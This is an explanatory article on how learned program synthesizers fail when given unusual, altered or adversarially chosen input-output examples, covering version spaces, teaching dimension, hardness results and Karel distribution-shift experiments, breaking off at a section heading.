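# Robustness of learned program synthesizers to adversarially chosen input-output examples

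## How programs are synthesized from examples

Programming by example (PBE) means constructing a computer program from a few input-output pairs. A user who cannot or prefers not to write code gives a program synthesizer two or three such pairs. The synthesizer returns a program that reproduces them and, ideally, handles the rest of the data correctly. The best-known PBE system is FlashFill, the Microsoft Excel feature that completes a column of text after the user types the first few entries.

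FlashFill began as a hand-designed search. In a learned synthesizer, a trained model writes the program or guides the search for it. Since 2016, learned synthesizers have matched or beaten hand-designed ones on several benchmarks, but those benchmarks consist mostly of ordinary examples. A synthesizer is robust to the extent that it still returns the right program when the examples are unusual, and in particular when someone has chosen them to make it fail. It can fail because the examples are correct but unlike the training data, because someone has altered them, or because they fit so many programs that no synthesizer could reliably pick the right one.

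### One task and the programs that fit it

Suppose a spreadsheet has a column of full names, and the user types two outputs: "Ada" next to "Ada Lovelace", and "Grace" next to "Grace Hopper". These two pairs are the specification, the set of examples that the synthesizer receives. At least four simple programs reproduce both, and they part ways on other names:

| Program | Mary Ann Evans | Jean-Luc Picard |
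|---|---|---|
| Text before the first space | Mary | Jean-Luc |
| Text before the last space | Mary Ann | Jean-Luc |
| First unbroken run of letters | Mary | Jean |
| "Ada" if the input starts with A, otherwise "Grace" | Grace | Grace |

If the user wants the text before the first space, the program that returns it is the target and the other three are rivals. A rival does not have to fit every example. "The first three characters" gives "Ada" for the first example but "Gra" for the second, so it fits only the first.

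The usual formal statement, which Li and Ellis (2024), in *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, also adopt, starts from a language L and a specification S of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). The programs that fit form the version space:

V(S) = { p in L : p(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i }

The synthesizer picks one program from V(S) and succeeds if that program is also correct on new inputs. Another correct example can only shrink the version space, and it never removes the target. Adding "Mary Ann Evans → Mary" eliminates the second and fourth programs in the table but leaves the third.

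L is normally a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language with only the operations needed for a particular kind of task. The absurd fourth program cannot be written in a language without if-statements, and Balog, Gaunt and colleagues (2016) note in *DeepCoder* that leaving out conditionals reduces the number of programs that fit any given examples. It also makes some targets impossible to express.

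When several programs fit the examples, the synthesizer must then rank them to choose which one to return, because the examples alone cannot determine which one the user wants. A popular rule is to return the shortest. FlashFill similarly prefers simpler and more general programs, as Gulwani, Harris and Singh (2012) explain in *Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples*. Such rules are guesses about what people tend to want.

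Human experts run into the same difficulty. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) describes a thread from an Excel help forum in which a user wanted to extract a code such as 865-000-0030 from longer lines. The expert's first program took the twelve characters after a closing bracket, and failed on a line without a bracket. The second found the first hyphen and counted characters to either side, and failed on a line with a hyphenated name. The third searched for the pattern of the whole code, and satisfied the user. Gulwani concludes that nobody can expect users to supply representative inputs at the outset. He also points out that a stricter version of the third program, accepting only digits, would have given identical results on that spreadsheet. An unintended program does harm only when it receives an input on which its output differs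 from that of the intended program.

### A symbolic synthesizer: FlashFill

FlashFill's original algorithm involves no neural network. It computes the version space more or less outright, in a compressed form.

For the input "Ada Lovelace" and the output "Ada", the algorithm marks four positions in the output (before the first letter and after each letter) and draws an arrow from every position to every later one. Each of the six arrows represents a piece of the output and lists every expression in the language that could produce that piece from the input. The arrow spanning the whole output, for example, lists both the constant text "Ada" and "everything from the start of the input to the first space". Any route along the arrows from the first position to the last, with one expression chosen from each arrow, is a program. The number of arrows grows only with the square of the output's length,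 while the number of programs they encode can grow exponentially.

The algorithm builds the same kind of graph for "Grace" and intersects the two. This eliminates the constant "Ada" and "the first three characters", since neither produces "Grace". When an intersection is empty, the algorithm sorts the examples into as few groups as it can and writes a conditional to distinguish them. Finally, it ranks the remaining programs. In Gulwani's prototype, a round took less than a tenth of a second on average, and users typically needed one to four rounds.

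Li and Ellis stress that classic methods of this sort make no statistical assumptions about the problems they are given, and that within their domains some of them always find a program that fits the examples. This is important for robustness because an odd-looking input does not disrupt the search. The ranking can still select a different program that fits the examples instead of the target, and the search cannot find a target outside the language.

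### Writing the program directly

The simplest learned synthesizer treats the task as translation from examples to program text. In *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis*, Bunel, Hausknecht and colleagues (2018) built one for Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid, turns, picks up and puts down markers, and checks for obstacles. Karel has loops and conditionals but no variables. Each example is a pair of grids, one from before the program runs and one from after.

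The model works as follows. A convolutional network (the type common in image recognition) turns each pair of grids into a list of 512 numbers. For each pair, a recurrent network then takes that list together with the last word of the program so far. The model pools the results across the pairs by taking the largest value in each position, and converts them into a probability for every possible next word. The probability of a whole program is the product of these steps:

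p(program | S) = ∏ₜ p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, S)

where sₜ is the t-th word. A beam search keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial programs at each step. In the full procedure the synthesizer runs the finished candidates, throws away those that break the grammar or contradict the examples, and returns the most probable of the rest.

The standard training objective teaches such a model to reproduce one reference program and penalizes it for writing any other, even one that also fits the examples. Bunel and colleagues call this problem program aliasing. In their illustration, a robot walks round a square and leaves a marker at each corner. One program repeats "put marker, move, turn left" four times, and another repeats the same actions while there is no marker underfoot. Both fit the example, although the second does nothing if a marker already lies on the starting square. With reinforcement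 learning that rewarded any program correct on all the pairs, including a held-out one, accuracy rose from 71.91% to 77.12%, while the share of programs matching the reference word for word fell from 39.94% to 32.17%.

*RobustFill* (Devlin, Uesato and colleagues, 2017) applied the same approach to string editing. Programs in its DSL cut pieces out of a text by position or pattern, change their case, and join them to each other and to constants. The best model reached 92% on 205 tasks from real spreadsheets, using a beam of 1,000 candidates. Running the candidates and checking them against the examples matters a great deal, because when the model made only one guess, it fitted the examples about half the time.

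### Guiding a search

A network can also leave the writing to a conventional search and merely suggest where to look first. DeepCoder does this for lists of integers. A program in its DSL is a short sequence of operations such as sort, reverse, filter or "multiply every element by 4". One of Balog and colleagues' examples maps

[-17, -3, 4, 11, 0, -5, -9, 13, 6, 6, -8, 11] → [-12, -20, -32, -36, -68]

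Suppose a program's output numbers are all negative, divisible by 4, and in descending order, which suggests that the program filters out the non-negative numbers, multiplies by 4, sorts and reverses. DeepCoder's network learns to recognize such clues and estimates how likely each of 34 functions is to appear in the program. The search tries combinations of the most likely functions first. If it finds nothing, it adds the next most likely function and starts again. On programs three operations long, this cut the time needed to solve 60% of the tasks from 861 to 27 milliseconds. A bad prediction slows the search, but given enough time the search can recover, unlike a model that writes the program in one go.

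DeepCoder makes its prediction once, from the examples alone. *Automatic Program Synthesis of Long Programs with a Learned Garbage Collector* (Zohar and Wolf, 2018) presents PCCoder, which predicts one statement at a time. After each statement, PCCoder runs the program so far on every example, so the next prediction can use the intermediate values. A companion network decides which of those values to drop from memory. The search widens its beam repeatedly until it finds a program or runs out of time. For targets 12 statements long, PCCoder found a fitting program in 67% of cases, compared with 4% for a reimplementation of DeepCoder.

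### Sampling from a language model

Large language models can write programs in a general-purpose language such as Python instead of a DSL. Li and Ellis found the off-the-shelf models of 2024 poor at the task, and fine-tuned an existing open model that had been pretrained on source code. The model reads the examples and produces many candidate programs. The system then runs each candidate on the given inputs, discards any that contradict an example, and returns one of the rest. The fine-tuned model almost never wrote a correct program on the first try; it needed tens or hundreds of samples, which took a few minutes per problem on a single graphics processor.

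On a hard set of text-editing tasks, the samples included a correct program for 88% of the problems, but the system returned a correct program for only 82%. For the 6% of problems that make up the difference, the system chose an incorrect program that fit the examples equally well. Neither drawing more samples nor checking them more strictly against the same examples would fix this ranking failure.

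### Predicting outputs without a program

A model can also predict the output for each new input directly, without producing a program, an approach known as program induction. Kant (2018), in *Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis*, illustrates the difference with an example in which Alice shows Bob the pairs (3, 9), (5, 25) and (9, 81), then asks for the value at 10, and Bob answers 100. However many answers he gets right, Alice cannot be sure that he is squaring the number rather than doing something close to it, but she can stop testing him if he states the rule.

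Devlin and colleagues compared the two approaches with nearly identical networks on their spreadsheet tasks. The synthesis network, which writes programs, got every held-out output right on 81% of tasks, while the induction network, which predicts outputs directly, did so on 53%. Much of the gap comes from checking candidate programs against the known examples, which can't be done with predicted strings, since the two networks did about equally well when the synthesis network had only one guess. The induction network was more often partly right, with some but not all outputs correct on a third of the tasks, compared with under a tenth for the synthesis network.

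### Why the training data are random

All these networks need huge numbers of programs paired with examples, and hardly any real ones exist, so researchers usually generate them. Devlin and colleagues had a few hundred real FlashFill tasks but trained their model on 256 million programs. In *Neuro-Symbolic Program Synthesis*, Parisotto, Mohamed and colleagues (2016) sampled programs uniformly from a string-editing DSL, used rules to construct inputs on which each program would run, and ran it to get the outputs. *Latent Execution for Neural Program Synthesis* (Chen, Song and Tian, 2021) calls random inputs "common practice" and uses them for a subset of C. Li and Ellis have a language model write new programs and inputs in the style of a small hand-made collection, but they also get the outputs by running the programs.

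This gives unlimited data with guaranteed correct outputs, but whoever writes the generator decides what a typical example looks like, often without much thought. Random programs are also strange. Chen and colleagues found that programs without loops or conditionals could solve nearly half of the Karel problems, although many of the original programs contained both. The Karel examples may also be more helpful than a real user's, because the generator makes sure that at least one example exercises each conditional. Devlin and colleagues argue that random data suffice because the model learns what the functions do rather than a particular distribution of data. Their 92% accuracy on real spreadsheets partly supports this, though other learned synthesizers lose accuracy when the inputs come from an unfamiliar source.

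### Fitting the examples and being right

Researchers use two tests of success: whether the returned program reproduces the given examples, and whether it is correct on held-out inputs, which the synthesizer never received. The difference between these tests matters more under attack than in ordinary use. Devlin and colleagues call passing the first a necessary but not sufficient condition for passing the second.

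| Synthesizer | Domain | Examples given | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karel model | Robot on a grid | 5 | Correct on those 5 and on 1 held-out pair |
| RobustFill | Text editing | Usually 4 | Correct on all 6 held-out inputs |
| DeepCoder | Integer lists | 5 | Fits the 5 examples |
| PCCoder | Integer lists | 5 | Fits the 5 examples |
| Fine-tuned language model | Lists, text, drawings | Varies | Correct on every held-out input |

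A synthesizer can run a candidate program to check whether it reproduces the given examples. If no program does, the system can report the failure, and the user can write the formula by hand or supply different examples. If a program fits the whole specification but is not the one the user intended, it passes the check, and the error goes undetected until someone notices a bad output. An induction model predicts outputs directly and produces no program to check, so by default its errors also come without warning.

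Scores that measure only whether a program fits the given examples can reward ambiguity. Zohar and Wolf openly count any fitting program as a success because, they say, finding one at all is hard in their domain. PCCoder solved 83% of their test problems when it trained and ran on five examples per problem, and 78% with ten. More examples shrink the version space, leaving fewer ways to succeed. In RobustFill's results, by contrast, extra examples raised accuracy on held-out inputs but left the share of fitting programs roughly level.

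Published Karel scores mix the two kinds of failure. The 77.12% above is for the model's most probable program, chosen without first discarding programs that contradict the five examples, so the other 23% includes errors that a simple check would have caught. A single held-out pair is also a weak test. Gupta, Christensen and colleagues (2020), who worked on the same benchmark in *Synthesize, Execute and Debug*, concede that small held-out sets can be an imprecise measure of whether two programs are equivalent. The held-out grid also comes from the same random generator as the other five, so an incorrect program that fails only on other kinds of grids will pass.

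## Who chooses the examples, and which failures count

Most benchmarks generate examples at random, with no attempt to make the synthesizer fail. In ordinary use, examples come from a user, a colleague, a file or another program, and may have been chosen carelessly or maliciously. If the inputs are odd but every output is what the target program produces, the specification is truthful, and the target still fits it. If someone other than the user has altered, added or removed examples, the specification is corrupted, and the target may no longer fit it. Some specifications of either kind would make any synthesizer fail, so a wrong answer does not by itself show that a particular synthesizer is fragile.

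### What an adversary can control

| Adversary's move | A possible setting | What the adversary knows | What the adversary wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the inputs, keep the outputs true | A vendor publishes sample inputs and outputs of a closed program | The program, and perhaps which synthesizers competitors use | Copies that match the samples and fail elsewhere |
| Choose the target program | The owner of a black box answers queries about it | Everything about the box | A program that nobody can reconstruct from its answers |
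| Alter up to k outputs | A co-editor works in a shared spreadsheet | The examples, the likely target, the software | A wrong program that the user applies to the whole column |
| Alter up to k inputs | A supplier provides the records next to which the user types | The records, and roughly what the user will type | The same |
| Delete examples | A colleague filters the rows before the user shares them | Which rows are unusual | A rival program that fits the ordinary rows |
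| Inject examples | A stranger writes a page from which a system retrieves examples | The kind of request that will retrieve the page | Wrong programs in reply to other people's requests |

Si and Zhang (2026), in *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example*, study the last four moves. Their main scenario is a shared sheet that tidies payment records. A co-editor, or someone using a stolen account, changes one output, and the synthesizer produces a program that cuts off an account suffix the previous program kept, or reads dates in the opposite order. The examples still look plausible, and the user applies the program to thousands of records without reading it.

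Their smaller example uses the two names from the spreadsheet above. Suppose the adversary changes the output for "Grace Hopper" from "Grace" to "Hopper". "Return the first word" now fits only the first row, and "return the second word" fits only the second. The two programs tie in a synthesizer that minimizes mismatches, and if it wrongly picks the second, it will return "Turing" for "Alan Turing". A random typo in "Grace" would rarely cause such a tie, because hardly any sensible program produces the misspelled word.

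The adversary's budget, k, is the number of examples it may change. Rewriting a whole output counts the same as changing one letter. This measure suits programming by example (PBE), where people supply examples one row at a time.

When an example is deleted, everything left in the specification is still true. The target program still fits, but so do programs that only the deleted row had ruled out. Deleting "Mary Ann Evans → Mary", for example, allows the program that takes the text before the last space. Injected examples can also be true. A hundred more two-word names would rule out no programs, but they could still sway a learned synthesizer, since its predictions depend on all the examples it receives. If an injected row repeats an existing input with a different output, no program can fit both, and a strict synthesizer returns nothing, which is inconvenient but noticeable to the user.

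The owner of a black-box program can also give false answers. An investigator trying to reconstruct the program sends it inputs and passes the answers to a synthesizer, so a false answer becomes an altered output in the synthesizer's examples. But the owner has less control over the examples than a vendor who publishes a fixed list, because the investigator picks the inputs.

Si and Zhang assume that the adversary knows the language, the synthesizer and how it generates candidate programs. This is reasonable for public tools, because an attacker can run them on a private copy of the spreadsheet and try edits until one works. It is less realistic for an attacker who poisons a web page and can't know which other examples the system will retrieve.

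There is little sign so far that anyone tampers with examples to attack PBE systems. Si and Zhang, writing in July 2026, cite no such attack in the wild, only incidents that they describe as analogues. A fault in a reporting pipeline at Public Health England delayed 15,841 COVID-19 cases in 2020, and a US Senate report on JPMorgan Chase's "London Whale" trades documented failures of risk models in a multi-billion-dollar loss. Both show how much harm data-processing errors can do, but neither involved poisoned examples. For retrieved examples, Si and Zhang point to experiments such as PoisonedRAG, which reported 90% success with five malicious texts against systems that look up documents for a language model. The worry about corrupted specifications therefore rests on how easily someone could tamper with examples and on what is at stake, rather than on a record of attacks. Truthful but unusual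 specifications can arise without an attacker, for example when a user's column happens to begin with strange names.

### Worst case and average case

Si and Zhang write the contest between designer and adversary as

min_S max_{Ê : d(E\*, Ê) ≤ k} err(S(Ê), p\*)

The target program is p\*, E\* is the clean set of examples, and Ê is a corrupted version of it. The distance d is the number of examples that differ, and err is how often the program that S returns is wrong on new inputs. Given a synthesizer S, the adversary looks for the most damaging Ê that changes at most k examples. The designer wants the synthesizer that minimizes this damage.

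As stated, the problem has a single known target, so a synthesizer can solve it trivially by ignoring the examples and always returning p\*. A useful guarantee has to hold for one synthesizer across all the targets that users might have in mind. This adds a second maximum, over p\*, which causes most of the difficulty.

Research on noisy examples usually studies average performance instead. *Program Synthesis Over Noisy Data with Guarantees* (Handa and Rinard, 2021) describes a random process that draws a hidden program and inputs for it, computes the outputs, and then corrupts them with certain probabilities. In this setting, a synthesizer is good if it has a high probability of recovering the hidden program.

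The same synthesizer can fare very differently under the two standards. Suppose there are 1,000 possible ways to change one row, and exactly one leads to a wrong program. If every change is equally likely, the synthesizer fails on an average of one in a thousand corrupted specifications, but an adversary who finds the bad change makes it fail every time. On eight tasks that Si and Zhang picked for their fragility, one chosen edit always caused a failure, compared with about a tenth of random typos.

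More data also helps less in the worst case. Handa and Rinard give conditions under which the probability of finding the right program approaches 1 as the examples accumulate. They assume that the inputs do not depend on the hidden program, and leave inputs chosen to be informative for later work. An adversary chooses uninformative inputs, and adding more of these may not help. If all the new rows are two-word names, a thousand of them still won't distinguish "before the first space" from "before the last space".

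For truthful specifications, the adversary chooses inputs to maximize the error, and the target supplies the outputs. Without some restriction on the inputs, no synthesizer can succeed, because the adversary can submit the same example, such as "Ada Lovelace → Ada", repeatedly.

### How many true examples identify a program

The opposite of an adversary is a teacher who knows the target and wants to convey it with as few examples as possible. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, used such a teacher to measure how many examples a learner needs at the very least. A teaching sequence for a program p is a list of true examples that p fits and no other program in the language does, not counting programs that behave identically. The teaching dimension of a language L is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for whichever program is hardest to teach:

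TD(L) = max_{p in L} min_{T teaches p} |T|

Goldman and Kearns defined teaching sequences for functions with yes-or-no outputs, but the definition works for any outputs. A teaching sequence must lead every learner that returns a program consistent with the examples to the target program. Without this requirement, the teacher and learner could cheat by agreeing on a code, such as one in which starting with example 17 means "program 17".

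Their most extreme case has a simple spreadsheet version. Suppose there are n possible non-blank cells. The language contains "copy the cell" and, for each of the n cells, a program that copies everything except that cell, which it leaves blank. One example teaches any of the programs with an exception. Teaching plain "copy the cell" takes all n examples, because each example eliminates only one other program. The teaching dimension is therefore one less than the number of programs, which is the maximum possible. Without plain "copy the cell" in the language, the teaching dimension falls to one.

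In a language with if-statements, you can add an exception for a particular input to practically every program. For example, a Python program can return "the text before the first space, unless the input is Alan Turing". If there is no limit on the possible inputs, no finite set of examples rules out all such programs, so the teaching dimension is infinite. *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) counts a teaching problem as solvable only when the dimension is finite. By that standard, Python programs can't be taught through examples, and a synthesizer has to rely on its ranking.

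Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, apply the teaching dimension to synthesizers that keep requesting examples until they have the right program. When the set of candidate programs is finite, the teaching dimension is a lower bound on the number of examples such a synthesizer needs in the worst case. They also prove that finding the smallest sufficient set of examples is NP-hard, meaning that no algorithm can do it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. It is hard because each example eliminates some of the rival programs, and picking the fewest examples that together eliminate all of them is the set cover problem, which is well known to be hard. When they wrote, the teaching dimension was unknown even for simple programming languages, such as one with loops and linear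 integer arithmetic, so a benchmark designer can't just look up how many examples a fair problem should include.

An adversary who gives only correct examples can supply far more than a teacher would need and still not show which program the user wants. Suppose a list has 1,000 names, of which 950 have two words and 50 have three. One three-word name, with its output, shows whether the user wants the text before the first space or before the last. An adversary could supply all 950 two-word names with correct outputs and never distinguish the two.

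### One corrupted specification, two targets

Altered examples create a stricter limit, which Si and Zhang state for any deterministic synthesizer. Two possible targets may behave differently on the inputs the user cares about, yet have clean specifications that use the same example inputs and differ in at most 2k outputs. Some corrupted specification is then within k changes of both, and a deterministic synthesizer given that specification cannot be right for both targets.

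Three rows are enough to show this for k = 1:

| Input | Text before the first space | Text before the last space | Corrupted specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace | Ada | Ada | Ada |
| Mary Ann Evans | Mary | Mary Ann | Mary |
| John Stuart Mill | John | John Stuart | John Stuart |

If the user wants the text before the first space, an adversary can produce the last column by changing only the output for John Stuart Mill. If the user wants the text before the last space, the adversary can produce the same column by changing only the output for Mary Ann Evans. The synthesizer receives the same rows either way, so it returns the same program. That program cannot return both "Edgar" and "Edgar Allan" for "Edgar Allan Poe", so at least one of the two users gets a wrong answer.

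The general proof works the same way. Let m be the number of given examples on which the target and the rival produce different outputs, known as the disagreement margin. Replacing the target's output with the rival's on ⌊m/2⌋ of those examples gives a specification that is ⌊m/2⌋ changes from the target's clean specification and ⌈m/2⌉ from the rival's. If m is at most 2k, neither number exceeds k.

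A synthesizer that chooses at random is still wrong at least half the time in at least one of the two cases, because its probabilities of being right in each add up to at most one. A larger model or longer search doesn't help either, because the missing information is not in the specification. With k = 0, the bound reduces to ordinary ambiguity.

To withstand k altered outputs, a specification needs at least 2k + 1 rows that separate the target program from each rival the user might plausibly want, which means three rows for one alteration and five for two. A user who gives only two examples therefore has no guarantee against even one altered output, in any language and with any synthesizer. Deletions are easier to withstand, since k + 1 separating rows are enough to leave at least one after an adversary deletes k.

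A synthesizer can still decline to answer. Si and Zhang conclude that specifications with low margins need more examples or an explicit warning that they are ambiguous. A synthesizer may also do well in practice by favouring the more common of two targets, which gives most users the right program but consistently fails those who want the other target.

### When no program fits

Sometimes the version space is empty because the examples contradict each other or because the language can't express a program that the user considers ordinary. A search through a finite set of programs can establish this by checking every one, but most languages allow programs of any length, so failing to find a program after an hour does not prove that none exists.

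Research on syntax-guided synthesis, in which a grammar defines the permitted programs, has produced ways to prove that a problem has no solution. *Proving Unrealizability for Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (2019) turns the grammar into a single program that makes arbitrary choices as it runs, so that its possible runs represent all the programs in the grammar. A standard program-analysis tool then checks whether any run could meet the specification. The resulting tool, NOPE, proved that 59 of 132 benchmark problems had no solution, where existing solvers ran out of time. *Exact and Approximate Methods for Proving Unrealizability of Syntax-Guided Synthesis Problems* (2020) computes a description of all the outputs that programs in the grammar could produce on the given examples. If none of those outputs is correct, no program in the grammar fits. The description is exact for one common kind of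 integer arithmetic.

These distinctions affect how an experiment should count failures. A synthesizer that times out on an impossible problem has not made a mistake, and a benchmark that includes altered examples may contain many impossible problems that no one has noticed.

The version space can also contain programs when the target is outside the language. *Automating Unrealizability Logic* (2024) gives the example of a program that should set x equal to y. The grammar excludes the assignment x := y, and every program in it has some upper limit on the final value of x, so none of them works for all y. But for any finite list of examples, some program fits, so proving that none works for all y takes infinitely many examples. A synthesizer using this grammar would return a program that passes every check against the specification but fails on larger values of y.

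### When a program exists but is hard to find

Even if the examples identify a program, finding it may take too long. The classic results concern finite automata, machines that read a string one letter at a time, move between a fixed number of states, and accept or reject the string at the end. E. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that finding the smallest machine consistent with a set of examples is NP-hard. *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples* (Lingg, de Oliveira Oliveira and Wolf, 2022) points out that Gold's proof was about Mealy machines, which produce outputs as they read, and that two later adaptations to ordinary automata contained errors. The paper supplies a correct proof for strings over a two-letter alphabet.

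The problem remains hard even if a slightly larger machine is acceptable. Pitt and Warmuth (1993), in *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated Within any Polynomial*, proved that, again assuming P ≠ NP, if the smallest machine has m states, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee one with fewer than m² states, or m³, or any other fixed power of m.

The difficulty comes from the examples, which can encode graph colouring, the problem of colouring the nodes of a network so that no two linked nodes match. *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) retells a proof by Zhang that does this. Each node and each link gets its own letter. For a link between nodes A and B, one example requires the machine to accept "A, link" and another requires it to reject "B, link". The machine must therefore be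 in different states after reading A and after reading B, since from the same state it would treat both strings alike. These states correspond to colours. With a few more examples to fix the details, a machine with K + 1 states fits all the examples if and only if K colours are enough for the network.

Dumitru and colleagues show that the problem stays NP-complete even if the examples consist of every prefix of one long string of zeros and ones. Someone who watches a single run of a black box and cannot restart it would have examples like these. They also review cases where the smallest machine is easy to find, such as when the examples include a set that is characteristic of the target or cover the possible strings thoroughly enough. So whoever chooses the examples can influence how long the search takes as well as how many programs fit.

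All these results concern the smallest machine that fits the examples. Hamza and Kunčak (2017) explain in *Minimal Synthesis of String To String Functions From Examples* that it is easy to build a machine that fits by memorizing the examples and returning a default output for everything else, but such a machine is useless because it doesn't generalize. Asking for the smallest machine is a way to make it generalize. For their string-editing machines, this problem is NP-complete even with one example and a limit of three states, if the number of different input letters can grow. It becomes polynomial when the alphabets and the number of states are both fixed. NP-hardness describes how difficulty grows in the worst cases, and it doesn't excuse a synthesizer that misses a four-operation program in a small DSL.

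General-purpose languages also allow programs that never finish. Kim (2024), in *Program Synthesis is Σ₃⁰-Complete*, studies a small language with loops, where a grammar may restrict which programs are permitted. Deciding whether any permitted program fits a finite list of examples is exactly as hard as the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops. No algorithm can solve that problem in general. A search can confirm that a fitting program exists by finding one, but if none exists, it may run forever. In unrestricted Python, a fitting program always exists for consistent examples, because a program can store them in a lookup table.

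Kearns and Valiant (1994), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, show that avoiding the search by predicting outputs directly, as induction models do, does not work in general either. Their argument starts from public-key encryption, where anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can encrypt as many messages as she likes, and each gives her a true example of decryption, with the encrypted message as input and the original as output. Decryption is also a compact function, since the key is short. If she could learn it in any form from these examples, she could read other people's messages.

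Kearns and Valiant refine this idea to prove that a polynomial-time method for learning logical formulas or finite automata from random examples could break the RSA cryptosystem and factor certain large numbers, even if the method only has to predict slightly better than chance. If those problems are hard, no such method exists. A decryption function would therefore be close to the best choice for the owner of a black box who wants to prevent copying, and the owner could still answer every query truthfully.

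### A test for brittleness

A synthesizer's failure to find a correct program is evidence of brittleness if the specification identified that program and some method could have found it with reasonable effort.

In a rich language, examples almost never single out one program, so a target counts as identified if the remaining programs agree on the inputs that matter, or if a ranking fixed in advance, such as "return the shortest program", puts the target first. Corrupted specifications also need a stated limit on the number of wrong rows. The obvious way to show that a program was findable is to find it with a symbolic search or another synthesizer given a similar amount of time. If every available method fails, it remains unknown whether the program was findable.

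| Case | Identified? | Findable? | Brittle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples are two-word names, and the synthesizer picks the last space instead of the first | Only if the ranking favours the first space | Yes | Not without such a ranking |
| Odd but true names eliminate every rival, a symbolic search finds the target, and a learned synthesizer does not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One output in the three-row table above is false | No | – | No |
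| Five rows separate the target from every rival, one is false, and the synthesizer follows the false one | Yes, if at most one row can be wrong | Yes, in a small language | Yes, if it is supposed to tolerate an error |
| The target is outside the language | No | No | No |
| The target is a decryption function | Yes, with enough examples | No, if the encryption is sound | No |

The most convincing experiments keep the target program fixed and change only the examples. If a learned synthesizer succeeds with ordinary inputs and fails with unusual ones, while a symbolic search succeeds with both, then the program could be found from the unusual examples and the failure comes from the learned component.

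Failures that do not count as brittleness can damage a spreadsheet just as much, but retraining the model will not fix them. The user has to supply another example, or the designer has to extend the language.

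## True examples from unfamiliar distributions

A synthesizer can fail even when every example is correct. Shin, Kant and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis* with the Karel model of Bunel and colleagues, which writes programs for a robot on a grid. They kept the target programs and changed only the grids, so every example output was still correct, but accuracy fell from 73.52% to 27.9%.

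### New grids for the same programs

Shin and colleagues first trained the model on its original data. It scored 73.52% on its usual test set, slightly above the 71.91% that Bunel and colleagues got with the same training method.

They then drew new grids for the programs in that test set. Height and width could each be anything from 2 to 16. Each grid also had its own wall ratio and marker ratio, drawn evenly between 0 and 1, which set the chance that a given cell contained a wall or markers. A cell with markers held between one and nine of them, all equally likely. If the program crashed on any of its five grids, or if one of its branches never ran, the researchers threw out all five and started again. Each set of examples therefore exercised the whole program. On these sets the model scored 27.9%. (The paper prints a drop of 44.6 points, but the two figures differ by 45.6.)

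To find out which features mattered, they also built twelve test sets in which all the grids were alike. Each cell in the table below gives the original model's accuracy, followed by the accuracy of the same kind of network trained on varied grids.

| Cells with walls | Cells with markers | Mostly 1 or 2 markers per cell | 1 to 9, equally likely | Mostly 8 or 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85% | 24.30% / 69.37% | 1.32% / 70.21% | 0.04% / 68.99% |
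| 25% | 65% | 21.08% / 63.25% | 2.98% / 63.74% | 0.08% / 62.78% |
| 65% | 25% | 16.63% / 65.83% | 13.31% / 67.39% | 6.63% / 68.09% |
| 85% | 5% | 15.99% / 77.32% | 12.88% / 78.63% | 12.98% / 80.19% |

The number of markers in each pile had the most effect, especially when markers covered most of the grid. This is odd, because a Karel program can check whether a marker is present but cannot count markers. A pile of nine differs from a single marker only in how many times the robot can pick one up. Pile size would hardly matter to a person reading the examples, but the original model almost never succeeded when most piles held eight or nine markers.

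The retrained network's scores show that the examples contained enough information and that a network of this design could use it. The original model was therefore brittle by the test in the previous section. The usual weaknesses of Karel scores also apply here. Because the one held-out grid resembles the other five, some of the retrained network's successes may be rival programs that would fail on ordinary grids. Some of the failures may be ones that a simple check would catch.

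The exact size of the drop is also uncertain. Suh and Timen (2020), in *Creating Synthetic Datasets via Evolution for Neural Program Synthesis*, rebuilt the twelve sets and measured an average of 29.61% for the original model, while the figures above average 10.68%. Both averages are far below 73%. Suh and Timen suspect that Shin and colleagues' copy of the model had trained badly.

### Easy programs that the training data left out

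Shin and colleagues also changed the programs while keeping the grids close to the originals. The model solved 0.64% of tasks whose programs had one while loop inside another, and 2.23% of those with a while loop inside an if-statement. Both structures were rare in the training data, but they may also be inherently harder, so these results are weaker evidence about the effect of unfamiliar distributions than the results for different grids.

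The model solved 99.24% of the programs in the usual test set that had no loops or conditionals. These should be the easiest programs, since they are just sequences of the robot's five actions (move, turn left, turn right, pick up a marker, put down a marker). Shin and colleagues then generated their own programs of this kind, up to 500 of each length from one action to eight, and took the input grids from the original training data. The model scored 16% on the one-action programs.

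The cause seems to be a filter applied to the original data. Every program in the original training and test sets has at least two actions, including at least one move. The model was therefore never trained on programs that only turn the robot, and the usual test set could not reveal this gap because it had been filtered the same way.

A random list of L actions contains a move with probability 1 − (4/5)^L, so longer programs are more likely to resemble the training data. Accuracy rises with length in much the same way, although longer programs should be harder to find:

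| Actions in the program | Share that the filter would have allowed | Original model | After adding such programs to the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 16.00% | 20.00% |
| 2 | 36% | 30.00% | 41.60% |
| 3 | 49% | 44.24% | 52.24% |
| 4 | 59% | 52.88% | 61.72% |
| 6 | 74% | 66.94% | 72.20% |
| 8 | 83% | 73.06% | 78.12% |

The filter can't be the whole explanation, however. For the last column, Shin and colleagues added 20,000 action-only programs of every length from 1 to 20, and the new model still solved only a fifth of the one-action tasks. They acknowledge that the old and new programs may differ in other ways they did not find. Whatever the reason, the failure is a clear case of brittleness. There are only five one-action programs, and each has a different effect on the grid, so trying them in turn would solve every one of these tasks.

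### Evening out the training data

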